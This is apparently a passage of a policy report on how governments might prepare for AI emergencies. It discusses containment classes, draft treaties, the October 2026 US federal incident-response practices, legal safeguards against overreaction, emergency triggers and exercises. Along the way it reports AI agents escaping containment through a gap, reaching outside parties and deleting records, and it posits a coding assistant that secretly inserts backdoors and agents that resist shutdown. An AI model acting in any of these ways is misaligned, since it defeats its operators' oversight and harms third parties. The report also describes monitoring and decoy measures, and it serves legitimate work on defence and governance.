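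Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 affects at most one data centre, Class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network, and Class 2 extends to electricity and industrial production. Each higher class would require approval from more senior officials. He also wants automatic circuit breakers that disconnect a system if the breaker itself fails. That seems right for an agent with access to outside networks, but it could be dangerous for a model that triages emergency patients, because a faulty breaker would shut down the service.

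He also recommends measures that would make drastic containment less necessary or less harmful, such as physical shutdown controls that only people can operate and more secure supplies of food and medicine. Secure food supplies would also help in a war or a flood, so a government could justify them even if it thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely.

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House model their proposal for ready-made treaties on the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was ready years before countries adopted the amendment. For AI, they want states to settle the main obligations and wording in advance but leave some parts as modules, so that negotiators can fit the treaty to the crisis. Existing bodies would monitor and enforce it where possible. Governments could also agree on "red lines" whose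 crossing would trigger particular steps, such as sharing warnings about AI-designed biological weapons.

A draft treaty would save time once governments wanted an agreement, but it wouldn't make them want one. Political support for the hydrofluorocarbon draft still took years. Draft treaties are therefore most promising for emergencies that resemble an assurance game, such as an escaped AI agent that threatens everyone. They would do much less to stop a race in which each side expects to gain by continuing.

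Chatham House's plan for AI institutes is easier to carry out because the institutes already test models and have agreements with developers. Wilkinson and colleagues would give them formal duties in a crisis and set up joint response teams among allies. One drawback is that an institute might have approved the model that later caused the emergency, in which case somebody else should review what went wrong.

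### The October 2026 federal guidance

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents while companies train and test AI agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" because of an executive order on official language, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

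The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Companies that merely use such agents may apply them too. The agencies ask developers to do the following, among other things:

- Give agents only the access they need, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway.
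- Plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits.
- Have a policy for shutting agents down, including when the monitoring itself fails.
- Preserve the model and its environment for investigators.
- Check the monitoring and shutdown mechanisms before restarting, and resume only if senior leaders accept the risk.
- Share details of incidents and near misses with the government, and tell the public as early as feasible.

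Several of these match OpenAI's mistakes in the summer. If the company had checked the containment thoroughly before it resumed testing in July, it might have found the gap its agents then used, though no checklist guarantees that.

The central definition, "control incident", covers only cases in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. If an attacker hid instructions in a web page and the agent obeyed them, the agencies would count its actions as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. That distinction helps engineers find the cause, but it is less useful to a hospital whose records the agent has deleted, because the hospital needs the same help either way.

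A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes a broader criticism in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October, and says roughly half reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent, so none belonged to the main audience of NIST's document. He recommends that potential victims keep their own logs where an agent can't alter them. His company has a commercial interest in this advice, but Australia's experience supports it, since the affected agency learned of the breach only from OpenAI.

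NIST plans to fill some of the gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering separate guidance on cyber incidents that involve AI and on harm from misuse or malfunction, and it may hold exercises. Progress has been slow. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for this kind of preparation in July 2025. The first practices came out 15 months later, after the incidents they might have helped prevent.

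The guidance also does little to prepare the government. A company that follows it will send officials a report, but someone must be able to assess it, warn likely victims and contain the agent if the company can't.

### Safeguards against overreaction

A government that becomes better at stopping AI systems may also stop them too readily. Six safeguards could reduce that risk, though each has a weakness.

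| Safeguard | What a law could require | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | Findings that independent experts can check | A real danger meets none of the conditions |
| Graded measures | More senior approval for each broader measure | Officials lose time moving up the scale |
| Least restrictive means | A written reason why a milder measure would not work | Officials reuse the same paragraph every time |
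| Fast judicial review | A hearing within days, on preliminary evidence | Judges defer to secret evidence |
| Sunset clause | A fixed end date, with new evidence for any renewal | Renewal becomes routine |
| Review afterwards | A public account of what officials knew when they acted | The agency judges itself |

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed reforms along these lines in an article for the Cato Institute. He focuses on state governors, whose emergency powers often cover any "man-made" disaster. Under his proposal, a governor could declare an AI emergency only after objective findings, perhaps from technical experts independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would have a fixed end date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Lawmakers would list the powers available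 in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over private property.

Frazier wants legislatures to do this now because of what happened during Covid-19. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them, and lawmakers in Kentucky, Ohio and elsewhere passed their own limits. Governors had already used the powers by then, and Frazier thinks the timing made the reforms needlessly partisan.

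Frazier's 14-day limit seems reasonable. Under a similar rule, the federal order against Anthropic in June would have lapsed without congressional approval by June 26, four days before the government withdrew it. But a vote alone is a weak check. Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent, so Frazier's demand for new evidence matters at least as much as the end date.

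The ban on taking over property is harder to accept, because California's power to take over property is one of the few that might be used on a data centre full of runaway agents. A better rule would replace that power with a narrower one to make the operator stop particular machines.

Fast judicial review can save money when an order is wrong. In the earlier example, stopping most commercial AI cost the economy about $1 billion a day for two days and $200 million a day after firms found substitutes. A court that ended a mistaken order after three days instead of 45 would save about $8 billion.

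Better monitoring also protects against overreaction. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend its whole system unnecessarily. Good logs therefore deserve as much support from people worried about overreaction as from those worried about delay.

A later review can be fair only if someone records the evidence while officials are deciding. Otherwise, investigators will judge the decision by its outcome. Such a record could have settled much of the argument over the June order.

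### Two hard cases for triggers

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that permits or requires an emergency measure. For example, a law could let officials restrict an AI system if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, gains access to the controls of critical infrastructure, or keeps running after being instructed to shut down.

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI coding assistant used by thousands of companies has been adding backdoors to their software. The danger is real, but it meets none of the conditions, because nobody has died or lost money, the assistant has not touched a power grid, and nobody has told it to shut down.

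Lawmakers could add a general clause for serious dangers they failed to foresee. Officials would sometimes misuse it or make mistakes, so its value depends on which measures it allows. Suppose officials use it 21 times and only one of the emergencies is real, with a potential loss of $1 trillion. If the clause allows only the $2 billion partial measure from the earlier example, which prevents 30% of the loss, all 21 uses cost $42 billion and prevent $300 billion of damage, a net benefit of $258 billion. If officials order the $20 billion shutdown every time, they spend $420 billion to prevent $500 billion of damage, and the net benefit falls to $80 billion. A general clause should therefore permit only cheap, short and reversible measures unless a judge approves more.

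Conversely, a false alarm could meet every condition. For example, a blackout across three states causes over $1 billion in damage on a night when the power company has an AI agent testing its defences. Genuine logs show that the agent reached the control system, and the agent does not respond to an instruction to shut down. The cause is a faulty router, which brought down the grid's communications and kept the instruction from reaching the agent.

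Independent experts could confirm every one of those facts and still be wrong about the cause. A law requiring officials to withdraw the model everywhere would then force them to make a damaging mistake, whereas a law permitting withdrawal would let them disconnect the one agent and send someone to look at the router. Gruetzemacher similarly considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for his most drastic measures, because a false alarm would do so much harm.

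Automatic measures make more sense when they are brief. If pausing most commercial AI cost $1 billion a day, a one-hour pause would cost about $42 million. If 11 out of 12 alarms were false, the 12 pauses for each real emergency would cost about $500 million in total. Twelve 19-day stoppages would cost more than $60 billion, even if substitutes reduced the losses.

### Do plans make emergency rule normal?

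Frazier worries that fear of AI could make officials comfortable with emergency powers before any emergency occurs. A detailed plan might add to this comfort by making a shutdown seem routine. But many states already let governors suspend regulations, restrict movement and take property after a "man-made" disaster. Without a plan, officials would have those broad powers and no instructions for using them narrowly.

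The limits that states adopted after Covid-19 are also evidence against the strongest version of the ratchet effect, since courts, voters and legislatures took powers back. But they did so only after governors had used those powers, and federal surveillance powers had a different history. The risk of a ratchet is greatest when lawmakers add new powers without removing old ones, so a law on AI emergencies should specify which older powers it replaces. Contact lists, laboratories and exercises raise little such concern because they give officials no new authority.

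### Can people game the triggers?

Companies have gamed fixed tests before, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less only during them. An AI developer could split one incident into several smaller ones, or blame an attacker's hidden instructions so that the incident no longer counted as "uninstructed". Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published danger thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one.

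Officials could also cheat by choosing experts who would give them the answer they wanted. A criminal might fake an alarm to get a victim's defensive AI tools switched off.

No record of AI triggers exists yet to show how common any of this would be. A sensible precaution is to publish the condition but keep the details of the test secret, as examiners do. Using evidence from several sources also helps, because a developer's logs, a cloud provider's records and a victim's records are harder to fake all at once. But each extra source takes time to check, so officials should require all of them only for measures that would do serious damage if the alarm were false.

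### Do exercises breed false confidence?

Plans made before a crisis can fail, even in countries that score well on preparedness. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain first and second for pandemic preparedness. Within months, the United States could not supply enough working coronavirus tests, and Britain was using plans made for influenza.

For AI, the more common problem seems to be that countries have not practised at all. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to and learning from incidents. Seven had them for sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders, and six for reporting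 incidents and near misses.

These figures probably overstate the world's readiness. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income, a group that scored better overall. The World Internet Conference also assessed published arrangements without testing whether they work, so a country could score well with a response team that has never spoken to a cloud provider. Secret preparations would make the figures understate readiness, since the assessors could not count them.

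An exercise is less likely to mislead officials if they can fail it. In 2026, Britain for the first time had people look for weaknesses in its assessment of 23 national response capabilities. An AI exercise could go further by running a harmless program on rented machines and asking officials, without warning, to get it stopped. They would time how long it took to find the right person, obtain an order and confirm that every copy had gone. If that took two days, the government would know that its plan could not contain a program that spreads within a day.
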